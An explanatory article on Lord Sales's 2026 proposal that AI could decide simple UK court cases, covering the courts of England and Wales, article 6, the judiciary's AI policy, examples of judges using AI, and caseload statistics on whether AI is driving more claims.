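# Lord Sales's proposal that AI could decide simple court cases

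## Who Lord Sales is, what he said, and the courts he was speaking about

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in November 2026 that artificial intelligence (AI) might come to decide some court cases, and that a smaller, more intensively trained group of lawyers and judges might supervise it. He spoke at a conference on AI and the legal profession at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), an article on the news site Legal Futures, reported the speech on 24 November.

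According to Hilborne, Lord Sales saw two ways in which AI might begin to decide cases. The parties to a particular class of dispute might agree to let AI decide it. European human rights law already recognises that people can give up some of their fair-trial rights if they do so voluntarily and knowingly. Alternatively, an AI system might make the first decision in a specialist field, and a human court would then review it. Lord Sales suggested this could work for regulatory, planning and welfare decisions, and mentioned low-value civil disputes as another place to experiment. He said more serious criminal proceedings were "plainly a very different matter". He was tentative, saying that AI "might" operate in this way and calling the arrangement an "interesting possible model".

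Lord Sales devoted much of the speech to training. Junior lawyers develop judgment by doing the routine work that AI now takes over, and he feared that lawyers and judges would lose the skills they need to check a machine's output. He said the profession might need fewer people, including an "expert cadre" who had learned to research, draft and reason for themselves.

### Lord Sales and his office

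Philip Sales became a barrister in 1985. From 1997 to 2008 he was First Treasury Counsel (called First Treasury Junior Counsel until 2006), the barrister who represents the government in its most important civil cases. According to *Lord Sales*, his official biography from the UK Supreme Court, he then became a High Court judge, joined the Court of Appeal in 2014 and reached the Supreme Court in January 2019. He also sat on two specialist tribunals, one for competition law and one for complaints about surveillance. As an advocate and then as a judge, he gained long experience of cases in which a court reviews someone else's decision, which is one of the arrangements he now suggests for AI.

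He has been deputy president since January 2026. The King appointed him on the advice of the Prime Minister and the Lord Chancellor, after an independent commission had recommended him. The deputy president helps the president to oversee the court's judicial work, meets parliamentarians and ministers, and leads the court's dealings with the highest courts of other countries, according to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *Lord Sales appointed as the next Deputy President*. (The Judicial Committee is the final court of appeal for a number of Commonwealth countries and British territories, and the Supreme Court's justices also sit on it.)

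Lord Sales's office lends weight to what he says about AI, but his speeches are not law. A Supreme Court judgment settles the dispute between the parties, and its reasoning binds the lower courts. A talk at a law firm does neither, and it does not commit him to a position. If a challenge to an AI decision reached the Supreme Court, he would have to decide it on the arguments he heard there. He has spoken publicly about AI since at least 2019, when he gave a lecture calling for an expert commission on algorithms. The printed version, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (Sales, 2021), includes a note that the views are his sole responsibility.

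Lord Sales does not speak for his colleagues. Botsford (2026) reported in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* that Lord Reed, the court's president, told students that AI could damage public trust as much as populism. He wanted the justice system to be very careful with AI, above all in judicial decisions. Lord Reed retires in January 2027. His successor, Lord Briggs, led the review in 2015 and 2016 that recommended an online civil court, and has more recently explored the use of AI in the Supreme Court's administration, according to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council's *Lord Briggs confirmed as the next President of the Supreme Court*.

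The power to act on the proposal lies mostly with others. Parliament could pass an Act giving legal force to an AI system's decisions. The Ministry of Justice makes policy for the courts and would probably have to draft such a law. Its agency, HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), runs the courts' buildings, staff and computer systems. The senior judges who lead the courts of England and Wales decide how judges may use AI. They include the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, and the Master of the Rolls, who leads civil justice.

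The judiciary's current policy stops short of what Lord Sales proposes. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, says AI is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". The approach is "cautious but positive", a phrase that Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, along with the views of the incoming Master of the Rolls, Sir Colin Birss. The minister Sarah Sackman sounded more impatient in September, when she argued that the country could not have City law firms at the cutting edge of AI while its courts remained "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). Her argument for modernising the courts still falls well short of a call for AI judges.

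### The courts of England and Wales

England and Wales share a single court system, which developed over about a thousand years without an overall design. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary admits in *Structure of the Courts & Tribunals system* that it is complicated and in places confusing. A case starts in a lower court or a tribunal, which makes the first-instance decision. Higher courts mainly hear appeals.

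Civil cases are disputes between people, companies or public bodies over matters such as unpaid debts, faulty goods and evictions. Most start in the County Court. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *County Court*, full-time district judges deal with most of its cases, and the more senior circuit judges also sit there. The court can order one side to pay money or hand over property, and if the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for bailiffs.

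Early in a defended case, a judge allocates it to a "track", generally based on its value and complexity, according to the housing charity Shelter. The small claims track has the simplest procedure and takes most cases worth up to £10,000. The European e-Justice Portal notes that the judge also considers what the parties want and may decide that a case worth less than £10,000 needs the ordinary procedure. Small claims are the most obvious candidates for the "low-value civil disputes" that Lord Sales mentioned. Larger and harder civil cases can start in the High Court, which also hears some appeals and reviews whether public bodies have acted lawfully.

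Tribunals do similar work, but Law Wales, a guide to the law that applies in Wales, describes the courts as fairly generalist, while each tribunal covers a specialist area such as tax or employment. The First-tier Tribunal hears appeals against the decisions of government agencies, such as a refusal to pay somebody a disability benefit. A dispute about the law can then go to the Upper Tribunal and sometimes on to the Court of Appeal. In planning, too, a local council usually makes the first decision, and the courts become involved later, if at all. An AI system that made "welfare" or "planning" determinations could therefore replace an official rather than a judge, depending on which stage it handled.

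All criminal cases begin in a magistrates' court, which tries most of them. The more serious cases go on to the Crown Court, where a jury decides whether the defendant is guilty. Magistrates are mostly volunteers without legal qualifications, so people who are not professional judges already make a large share of criminal decisions.

A party who loses may be able to appeal. Dame Victoria Sharp, the president of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, said in a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary that judges decide cases on the evidence in court and the applicable law, and that the appeal system exists to correct their mistakes. On a small claim, an appeal from a district judge normally goes to a circuit judge. Other civil appeals go to the High Court or the Court of Appeal, and a very few reach the Supreme Court. An appeal court considers whether the first judge made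 a mistake, and does not usually hear the witnesses again. "Review" can mean a complete rehearing or only a check for legal error, so a promise that a human court will review an AI system's decisions is worth much more if it means a complete rehearing.

Lord Sales sits on the Supreme Court, which is the final court of appeal in civil cases for the whole United Kingdom, and in criminal cases for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lower courts and rules of procedure, though some tribunals cover more than one part of the UK. The small claims limit, the tracks and the judges' policy on AI are those of England and Wales.

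### Article 6, litigants in person and language models

Both of Lord Sales's legal routes depend on article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds the UK. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets the Convention, and lawyers call the court's case law "Strasbourg jurisprudence". The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on article 6 in British courts.

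The article applies to decisions on a person's "civil rights and obligations" and on "any criminal charge" against them. That person has a right to a fair hearing, held in public and without unreasonable delay. The tribunal that hears the case must have a legal basis, be independent and not favour either side. The court must give its judgment publicly, but it may exclude the press and public from a trial for reasons such as protecting children. A person facing a criminal charge is also presumed innocent and has certain minimum rights, including time to prepare a defence, legal assistance, the chance to examine witnesses and, where necessary, an interpreter. The article does not use the word "judge" or define "tribunal".

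Litigants in person, who conduct a case without a lawyer, are common in small claims because a lawyer can cost more than the claim is worth, and the winner usually cannot recover that cost from the loser. Many now use AI to write their documents, which has some benefits. According to the Law Gazette, the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, told a House of Lords committee that judges had found submissions from litigants in person who used AI "more helpful" than submissions from those who did not.

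The AI in question is usually a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a very large amount of text to generate text. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. A user types a question or pastes in documents, and the model produces an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. The same model can draft a claim, summarise the evidence or write something that looks like a judgment. In a speech of April 2026, which Tumbridge and Peake quote in a guide for lawyers, Birss said it was new and significant that machines now "at least appear to operate on the basis that they understand English".

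An LLM chooses likely words, which are not always true. After seeing thousands of legal citations, it can produce another with plausible parties, a year and a page number for a case that never happened. Such a fabricated citation is often called a hallucination. Sharp has described the courts as grappling with false legal material, according to Legal Futures' *Senior judge warns AI could compromise judicial independence*. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was Master of the Rolls before Birss, expected hallucinations to disappear before long. A reader can easily detect a fabricated citation by looking up the case, but needs more skill to notice that an LLM has misdescribed a real one.

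### The claims behind the proposal

The proposal depends on five claims. Lord Sales argued for some of them, others come from his colleagues, and the rest are implicit assumptions.

1. **Courts face more claims than they can handle.** This is the practical reason to consider AI at all. Lord Briggs supplied the most striking image for what is coming when he gave Briggs (2026), *AI and Civil Justice*, a keynote address in Oxford, the subtitle "Preparing for the Tsunami". Whittaker, in *AI and the Civil Justice System*, summarised his warning as being that AI will transform civil justice faster than the system is ready for. Sharp has pointed to a backlog that already exists: the number of open Crown Court cases doubled between 2019 and 2025. But the Crown Court tries serious crime, which Lord Sales set apart from his proposal, so that backlog is weak support for AI decisions in small civil claims.

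2. **Some cases are simple enough for AI.** Lord Sales picked out his candidates by subject and by value. Neither is the same thing as simplicity, and a dispute over £500 can turn on which of two witnesses is lying.

3. **AI can decide those cases well.** Vos went further than Lord Sales here. He urged lawyers to think about how to deliver justice once AI can decide both civil and criminal cases at least as reliably as people, and far more cheaply and quickly, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*.

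4. **The law can allow it.** Here Lord Sales relied on article 6 case law about the waiver of rights, meaning a party's voluntary and informed decision to give them up, and about specialist decision-makers whom a court supervises.

5. **People can supervise it, if they are trained to.** Lord Sales thought it unsustainable to insist that humans check AI-generated judgments while cutting away the work that teaches them how.

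## What it means for AI to decide a case, and what English judges may use AI for now

English judges already use AI to summarise documents and to put judgments into plainer language. Lord Sales suggested that an AI system might itself determine who wins. In some arrangements between these two, a judge formally makes the decision after a machine has done much of the weighing. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, a research article, sorts AI's possible roles into assistance, procedural functions and fully autonomous adjudication. Discussing the proposal requires finer categories, because most of the difficult arrangements fall between assistance and autonomy.

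### One unpaid invoice

Suppose a decorator paints a café and sends an invoice for £900. The owner refuses to pay, saying the decorator left out the second coat they had agreed on. He brings a small claim, and each sends the court a short statement with emails and photographs. AI could be involved in this case at any of six levels.

1. **Managing the file.** The system checks that the claim form is complete, sorts the documents and proposes a hearing date. It might delay the case, but it has no bearing on who should win.
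2. **Summarising the evidence.** The system reduces forty emails to a page and builds a chronology. The judge still weighs the evidence, though she may meet it first in the summary.
3. **Drafting reasons.** The judge hears both sides, concludes that the owner owes £700, and has the system write up the explanation for her to correct.
4. **Recommending an outcome.** Before the judge has formed a view, the system processes the whole file and proposes an award of £700, with reasons. She can accept, change or reject it.
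5. **Deciding subject to review.** The system orders the owner to pay £700, and a human judge looks at the case afterwards, perhaps only if one side asks.
6. **Deciding finally.** The system's order ends the case, and neither side can take it to a human judge.

AI adjudication, in which the system itself determines the outcome, begins at "deciding subject to review". Lord Sales's suggestion for specialist fields is at that level. His other suggestion, that the parties could agree to let AI decide, could also be at that level, or the decision could be final if the parties also gave up any appeal.

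Many money claims involve no judging. If the café owner ignored the claim, the decorator could ask for judgment in default, and court staff would normally enter it without a judge considering whether she owed the money. A computer that took over that step would replace clerical work. The arguments about AI judges concern defended claims.

### Where helping becomes deciding

The judge's order looks the same and carries her name whether she or the AI decided the case. If she settles on £700 and then asks the AI to draft her reasons, it has helped her explain her own decision. If the AI proposes £700 and she adopts the figure without considering the evidence, the AI has in substance decided the case.

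In *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC*, a 2025 tax case, the Upper Tribunal held that a fair reading of a decision must make it clear that "the judge has brought their own independent judgment to bear". A judge who pasted in one side's argument and added a line at the end would fail this test. The test is much less useful for detecting an AI draft that the judge never read, because a language model can produce reasons that deal with both sides' points, mention the right photographs and sound like a judge. The café owner could read the whole decision and find no sign that the judge hadn't read it. Proof would have to come from outside the text, for example from a record of when the judge opened the file and what she changed.

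For this reason, a draft that the judge signs unread is a hard case. Legally, a human has decided, and the order binds the parties unless a court sets it aside, but only the AI system has assessed the emails. The judge would be failing in her duty, just as she would if a human assistant had written the draft. But district judges do not generally have assistants to write their judgments, whereas an AI system could supply a draft in every small claim, so judges could be tempted to sign without reading in thousands of cases.

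In a milder version, one judge might read the draft carefully but never open the photographs. Another might look at everything, but only after seeing the proposed figure, when automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong) could already be affecting her. Even a summary can settle a case. If it leaves out the email in which the owner agreed that one coat would be enough, the judge may reach the wrong result entirely by her own reasoning. The most important factor is how much of the underlying evidence the judge considers for herself, which the official description of the tool does not reliably show.

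### The judges' policy of October 2026

Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued its position statement in October 2026. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, the statement guides senior judges in their work with HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice on training, pilots and AI governance. It accompanies separate guidance for individual users. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges and tribunal members under the Lady Chief Justice and the Senior President of Tribunals, along with their clerks, assistants and legal advisers. The Supreme Court is a separate institution, so that guidance does not govern Lord Sales's work.

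The statement bars AI from determining the outcome of a case. AI also may not displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, according to *England*, a Scottish Legal News report on the statement. In the decorator's case, the judge could not let an AI system decide whether the photographs show only one coat of paint.

The judges have begun with lower-risk uses. Their pilots have covered:

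- transcribing and summarising material;
- redacting documents;
- building chronologies and analysing documents;
- rewriting text in accessible language;
- administrative and leadership tasks.

Nearly all of this is managing the file or summarising the evidence, though "document analysis" is vague and could cover more than that. The list does not include recommending an outcome. A judge might argue that a recommendation does not replace her own reasoning if she thinks the case through afresh, but she would have to show that she had done so.

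The responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it, as Rose reported. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to the standard that large organisations expect and have no web access. A steering group under the lead judge for AI examines the legal, ethical, security and operational issues before any new product or use can proceed. The Judicial College provides judges with training sessions and written guidance. The pilots have tested how reliable the tools are and how much human checking they need.

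A judge who signed an unread draft would plainly breach these rules. But the rules are hard to enforce, because the judge who must check the draft is usually the only person who knows whether it was checked.

The guidance for individual judges is similarly restrictive. It accepts AI for summarising large amounts of text and for administration but warns against using it for legal research and analysis, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*. When the judiciary updated the guidance in 2025, Birss stressed judges' "personal responsibility" for everything produced in their name, the UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025) reported.

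Judges have two secure AI systems, according to the New Law Journal: a version of Microsoft Copilot available to all of them, and another that HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice developed in-house. In *Judging AI*, the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg reports that a part-time judge told him the judges' Copilot was "not very adept" and found sources of law less easily than the big commercial models. That tempts judges to use other tools. Sargeant's July 2026 evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice*, found that judges were among those making increasing informal use of general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. The October statement forbids judges from using such a tool for judicial work unless it is approved.

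Lord Sales's proposal conflicts with this policy wherever AI would replace a judge. Birss requires a human to approve the output before it has any effect. In the specialist-field model, the AI system would decide first and the human court would become involved afterwards. The café owner could therefore receive an order that no judge has considered, and she would have to challenge it to get a judge's attention.

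Lord Sales's proposal and the statement are compatible in some other respects. Lord Sales was talking about what might become possible, while Birss was setting rules for what judges may do now. The judiciary intends to revise its approach as the technology develops and the pilots produce results. The statement covers only judicial work, so a council that used AI to refuse a planning application would not breach it.

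### What judges and courts are doing with AI

The best-documented English example of a judge using AI is a tax case in the First-tier Tribunal, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Eleven appellants were challenging capital gains tax bills that arose from arrangements involving offshore trusts. They asked the tribunal to make HMRC, the tax authority, disclose five categories of documents. Judge Christopher McNall granted part of the request. He then added eight paragraphs about his use of AI, although he noted that judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work.

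McNall used Copilot Chat, mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and did not use AI for legal research. He quoted the *Medpro* test and wrote that the judgment applied in weighing the arguments and framing the order "has been entirely mine". He also cited a practice direction in which the Senior President of Tribunals encouraged full use of tools that help produce decisions quickly.

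He said the application suited AI because it was a discrete procedural matter, both sides had put their whole case in writing, and he did not have to hear evidence or decide whether anyone was honest. About £15 million was at stake. The decorator's claim is worth far less, but it fits McNall's criteria less well if the decorator and the café owner give conflicting accounts of a conversation about the second coat.

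*VP Evans* belongs under summarising the evidence. Irish Legal News' headline, *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*, put it higher on the scale, under drafting. The article described the decision as apparently the first published one of its kind in the UK. McNall's account supports the lower placing, but with some uncertainty, because he said he used AI "principally" for summarising and did not describe any other use. Because he disclosed this, the parties know that a machine summarised their submissions and can look for resulting errors, but they still have to trust what he says about the checking.

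A family judge has used AI to explain a decision she had already made. In *Re B*, Judge Hesford wrote a full judgment in care proceedings and then used the judges' Copilot to generate two simpler versions for the parents, who had learning and cognitive difficulties. One was a short narrative and the other a set of bullet points, according to *AI in the family courts* (2026) by the law firm Cripps. The AI could not affect the result, but a mistake could still have misled the parents about the court's reasons.

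In June 2026 David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, announced AI legal assistants for criminal cases in the Crown Court, along with AI tools for judges (Computer Weekly, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*, 2026). Ministers hoped to save thousands of hours of trial preparation and reduce the record backlog. The Ministry of Justice promised to test the assistants in "highly controlled" conditions before any wider use, and said they would have no role in judicial decisions (Sud.ua, a Ukrainian legal news site, *Judges in the UK Will Get AI Assistants to Prepare Criminal Cases*). Critics feared that AI errors would end up in judgments, and that the government would use AI as a cheap substitute for funding the courts properly.

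The assistants were probably not in routine use by the autumn. In October the judiciary still described its work on summaries, chronologies and document analysis as pilots. The plan does not contradict Lord Sales, who set serious crime apart when he talked about AI decisions, because preparing a Crown Court case is a different task from deciding one. Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, also wanted AI to assist human decision-making rather than replace it, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

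In September 2026 Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, called for the courts to keep up with City law firms, partly because English law competes with other countries' law for international business. Rose reported that she said her department was adopting transcription and case summarisation tools for judges, and wondered whether AI could direct people to sources of "human legal advice". HMCTS (2026) is exploring similar tools, along with search and anonymisation, and promises in its AI plan that AI will not replace people or judicial decisions.

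### Byrom's warning about private suppliers

In "Delegated by default?", a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, Dr Natalie Byrom warns that courts could come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that they should. She argues that courts and government increasingly rely on private technology providers by default, without adequate regulation, oversight or safeguards, according to a summary ExChange Wales published in November 2026. She recommends better governance, more transparency and stronger protection for consumers.

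Byrom's subject is family justice, where the stakes and emotions differ from those in a dispute about an invoice. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, reported one of her concerns, that the AI tools litigants use could undermine efforts "to de-escalate conflict". Her argument about suppliers applies more widely. A company that provides summaries to the County Court would choose the underlying model, decide when to update it and influence what the summaries leave out. If the court later let the same product recommend outcomes, the change might look like an ordinary software upgrade.

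Before Byrom published, ministers had stated their position in two written parliamentary answers, both titled *Courts*. In November 2025, Sackman (2025) said that the judges' Copilot had gone through a data protection assessment. In December, Levitt (2025) replied to a question about safeguards for the Ministry of Justice, saying that the independent judiciary had its own policies and had issued guidance on safe and transparent use. These answers deal with judges' conduct and data security, but they don't address most of Byrom's point about dependence on suppliers.

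The October statement partly meets it, because the steering group must now assess each new product and use. But the group's remit is the judges' own tools, and cannot extend to the commercial products that litigants choose. Sargeant counted 45 AI and data-driven tools in use or development across courts, government departments, advice services and private providers. She also found plenty of evidence on efficiency but very little on whether the tools help people to obtain justice, according to Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*. If the steering group has only efficiency data, it could approve a product that saves time but makes outcomes worse.

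### Who has the legal power to decide

A district judge would normally decide the decorator's claim. The County Courts Act 1984 lists the office-holders who are judges of the County Court, and all of them are people. Tribunals likewise consist of judges and members appointed under statute.

Some court staff can also make judicial decisions. The Courts and Tribunals (Judiciary and Functions of Staff) Act 2018 allows procedural rules to give certain judicial functions to authorised staff, who are independent of ministers when they exercise them. In the County Court, legal advisers make routine procedural decisions, such as whether to extend a deadline, and a party who disagrees can ask a district judge to reconsider. Lord Sales's specialist-field model is similar, but with AI in place of the legal adviser. However, the 2018 Act provides for authorising people, so the committees that write the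 rules could not use it to authorise software.

A judge also could not delegate the decision. Under English public law, someone to whom Parliament has given a power of judgment is generally expected to exercise it personally, unless the legislation allows otherwise. A judge may take advice and use tools, but if she announced that she would adopt whatever award the system produced, the loser would have a strong ground of appeal.

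Judges can probably use AI without a new Act, even to recommend an outcome, so long as the judge really decides. Judicial policy and procedural rules can govern that use. Parliament would almost certainly have to legislate before an AI system's order could bind the café owner without a judge's decision, even if she could go to a judge afterwards. The Act would also have to be compatible with article 6, and Hogan Lovells point out that it is uncertain whether a machine can be an "independent and impartial tribunal". Different legislation applies when parties agree to have AI settle their dispute outside the courts, by arbitration.

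Parliament has already legislated for automatic decisions in narrower settings. The Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make decisions on benefits if an official is responsible for operating it. An automated first decision on benefits may therefore already have a legal basis, although the Act long predates language models. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 provides for automatic online convictions for some minor offences, with a fixed penalty, where the accused pleads guilty and accepts the procedure. Neither Act allows a machine to decide a contested claim in court, but they suggest that Parliament would use express words if it wanted to allow this.

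Whittaker reported that Lord Briggs similarly regards the use of AI in courts as ultimately a democratic question, not one for judges. He thinks AI may suit low-value online consumer claims, but that people are more likely to want a human when their liberty, home, livelihood or children are at stake. He also wants complete transparency about how far AI is assisting or replacing judges.

### Reports of robot judges abroad

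Estonia's supposed robot judge, the example that people cite most often, is not a precedent for Lord Sales's proposal. The story began in 2019, when the magazine *Wired* reported that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had asked officials to design a robot judge for claims below €7,000. The ministry denied this in 2022, saying that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human judges, either for small claims or for court proceedings generally, though it was interested in automating procedural steps.

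There have been similar reports about China's heavily digitised courts. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court instructed courts that AI must not replace judges in deciding cases, however far the technology advances, but that judges may use its output for reference. China's official position resembles the English one, though individual courts may not always follow it.

The Rotterdam District Court in the Netherlands has gone further than the English pilots. It tested AI as an aid to drafting the part of a criminal judgment that explains the sentence, according to a submission by the European Criminal Bar Association, ECBA (2025). Lord Sales treated criminal cases as very different from the cases he proposed for AI. Italy, by contrast, has limited judges' use of AI by law. The bill that its Senate approved in March 2025, and which became law that September, allows AI to support administrative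 tasks but reserves interpretation of the law, evaluation of evidence and judgment to human judges. Brazil lets judges use AI products only after mandatory training, an example that Lord Briggs has recommended for study.

Draft guidelines on generative AI in courts from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, would guarantee effective access to a human judge and prevent AI outputs from ever being binding. Such guidelines are not law, but they would pose a problem for Lord Sales's specialist-field model. The café owner would have access to a human judge, but if she had to pay the £700 unless she went to one, the AI system's order would be binding in the meantime.

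## Whether AI is increasing the number of court claims

Lord Briggs expects AI to produce a "tsunami of small to moderate value civil claims" from litigants in person. He said in an April 2026 speech, *Perfect Law Conference on Global Class Actions and Mass Torts*, that he had used the word "tsunami" before, and in May he built his Oxford address around it. Sir Geoffrey Vos had made a similar prediction in a lecture at the Old Bailey in February. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, by Tomlinson and Meers, quotes Vos as saying that almost every litigant in person and small business now uses AI, and that there will be many more claims because AI can create them for free. By August *The Economist* was claiming that AI was "breaking the British state", so the idea was already widespread when Lord Sales spoke in November.

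Lord Briggs and Vos were both predicting how litigants would probably use AI, based on what it can do. Their predictions could be right even if the courts have seen little effect so far.

### Why cheaper drafting could mean more claims

Suppose the decorator with the unpaid £900 invoice thinks he has a 60% chance of winning, which makes the claim worth £540 to him on average. A lawyer would charge £500 to prepare it, and court fees and a day off work would cost another £200. With costs of £700, he would do better to forget the invoice. If AI prepares the claim for free, his costs fall to £200 and it makes sense to sue. At those odds, the smallest claim worth bringing falls from about £1,170 to about £330, and many disputes fall between those two figures.

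AI lowers the cost of bringing a claim, and claimants respond to costs. When the government introduced fees for employment tribunal claims in 2013, the number of claims fell by roughly two-thirds. The Supreme Court held the fees unlawful in 2017.

However, AI removes only the cost of drafting and basic advice. Lord Briggs told the April conference that the stress of litigation, the risk of paying the other side's costs and having to fight a large, rich company would still put people off. AI should therefore increase claims most where those deterrents are weakest, as in small claims, which carry little costs risk, and in tribunals that charge no fee.

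Lord Briggs pointed out that an AI platform may take seconds to draft a claim, but court staff and judges take far longer to read and respond to it, and the defendant has to read it too. The civil courts once made an annual surplus of about £100 million, which might have paid for more judges, but the pandemic wiped it out. He doubted that taxpayers would fund a large expansion while the criminal courts had a stronger call on the money.

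AI could add to this work by producing more claims, longer documents or worse documents. Each needs separate evidence and can occur without the others. Their effects also multiply, so if a tribunal receives 28% more claims and each takes 20% longer to read, its reading time rises by 54%.

### The County Court's record year

The County Court received 571,250 claims between April and June 2026, 11% more than a year earlier and the most in any quarter since the Ministry of Justice began publishing quarterly figures in 2009. AI probably did not cause most of this increase. According to Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026), the ministry attributed it mainly to claims over parking on private land. Claims for less than £500 rose by 21%, to 245,000.

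A parking company that sues thousands of motorists already has templates and software, so a chatbot saves it very little. Such companies can also change the national number of claims by themselves. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* for July to September 2025 attributes claim volumes largely to "bulk user behaviour", which it says could make them fluctuate significantly.

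Most of these claims never reach a judge. Of the 368,000 judgments in April to June 2026, 94% were default judgments against people who had not responded. Defended claims rose by 15% to 82,000, but trials fell by 10% to 12,000, according to Solicitors Journal's *Judicial review claims rise significantly* (2026).

AI might be helping motorists to defend themselves, which would increase the courts' work without increasing the number of claims. The totals show little sign of this so far. Defended claims were equal to about 14% of new claims in April to June 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) also gives about 14% for the last three months of 2025, with 65,000 defended claims and 454,000 new ones.

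Waiting times do not yet suggest that the courts are overwhelmed either. Small claims that reached trial took a median of 41 weeks, less than a week longer than the year before, and the median for larger claims fell by about six weeks to 55.9. But most of those cases began in 2025, so a surge in claims in 2026 would affect waiting times only later. A few thousand extra claims from people like the decorator could also easily go unnoticed in a total of 571,250.

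### Judicial review

The argument that AI is increasing claims is stronger for judicial review, in which a court considers whether a public body has acted lawfully. There were 1,328 applications in April to June 2026, 42% more than a year earlier. Of these, 890 were civil cases outside immigration, the most since quarterly reporting of that category began in 2007.

Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, set these figures in a longer series. They counted 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026 and doubled that to project 5,260 for the year. This would be 44% more than the 3,647 in 2025 and 78% more than the 2,953 in 2024. (Guy and Tomlinson give the increases as 36% and 56%, apparently because they divided by the average of the two years' totals instead of the earlier year's total.) Applications barely rose between the first and second quarters of 2026, so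 the growth may already be slowing.

They also caution that the numbers are less remarkable over a longer period. Immigration cases pushed the total up in the mid-2010s, and the civil caseload regularly exceeded 2,000 a year in the 1990s and 2000s, long before AI chatbots were available.

Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the Administrative Court, which hears judicial reviews in the High Court, "suspects" that litigants in person are now filing claims with AI's help, according to the minutes of a June meeting with the court's users. His suspicion deserves some weight because he sees the court's work closely, but the minutes give no figures. The Law Society's president, Mark Evans, pointed instead to cases about education, housing and homelessness. People may have more to complain about in those areas, but many of them also cannot afford a lawyer and may turn to AI, so both explanations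 could be true.

Guy and Tomlinson were surprised that AI might be affecting judicial review at all. They would expect it to increase complaints to councils and ombudsmen first, because these usually cost nothing. If AI is also increasing judicial reviews, which are expensive and technical, its effect on cheaper procedures could be much larger.

They propose to look for the effect at the permission stage. A claimant needs the court's permission before a judicial review can go to a full hearing, and a judge refuses it if the claim is not arguable. No lawyer has screened the AI-assisted claims of people who represent themselves, so if these claims are numerous and weak, judges should be refusing permission more often. The test can detect an increase in weak claims, but an unchanged refusal rate would not rule out an effect from AI, because AI could be adding good and bad claims in the same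 proportions as before. A higher refusal rate could also have another cause, such as fewer people finding a legal aid lawyer.

Recent quarters are especially hard to use for this purpose. Local Government Lawyer's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026) reported that judges had so far granted permission in 31 of the 410 cases against local authorities and 12 of the 400 against the Home Office. Those numbers are low because many applications were still waiting for a decision.

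### Employment and benefit tribunals

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that employment tribunals received about 14,000 single claims in April to June 2026, 28% more than a year earlier, and had about 70,000 open at the end of June. A single claim is one that a worker brings alone, rather than as part of a group claim against one employer. The Ministry estimates that the open caseload may include an overcount of about 3%.

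The rise in claims only partly explains the 70,000. The tribunals completed 6,100 single claims in the quarter, 6% fewer than a year earlier, so the backlog grew by about 7,900. If claims had stayed at the previous year's level of about 10,900, the backlog would still have grown by about 4,800. The extra claims therefore account for about 3,100 of the increase.

Judge Barry Clarke, who leads the employment tribunals in England and Wales, told a meeting in March that there was no obvious explanation for the increase. According to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026), he said that judges considered AI a possible factor in more complex claims but called that view anecdotal.

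Appeals over benefits rose even faster, by 55% to 46,000. Unlike judicial reviews, they are free to bring and designed for people without lawyers, so they are a likely place for AI to have an effect. But the increase ranged from 48% for Universal Credit and 52% for Personal Independence Payment (a disability benefit) to 187% for Disability Living Allowance. A chatbot can help with all three, so something particular to Disability Living Allowance, such as a change in the number of refusals, probably explains part of its steeper rise.

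It is much too early to tell from success rates whether AI is producing hopeless appeals. Claimants won 60% of the cases in which the benefits tribunal held a hearing, the same share as a year earlier, but the average appeal completed in the quarter was 37 weeks old. A typical one therefore dated from around August 2025, before most of the surge. If the new appeals are weaker, the success rate should start to fall in late 2026 and 2027.

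Immigration appeals, by contrast, fell by 21%. The ministry attributes their earlier rise to the Home Office's work on old asylum claims, because each refusal can be appealed. AI was equally available in both periods, so the number of official decisions evidently affected appeals far more than AI did.

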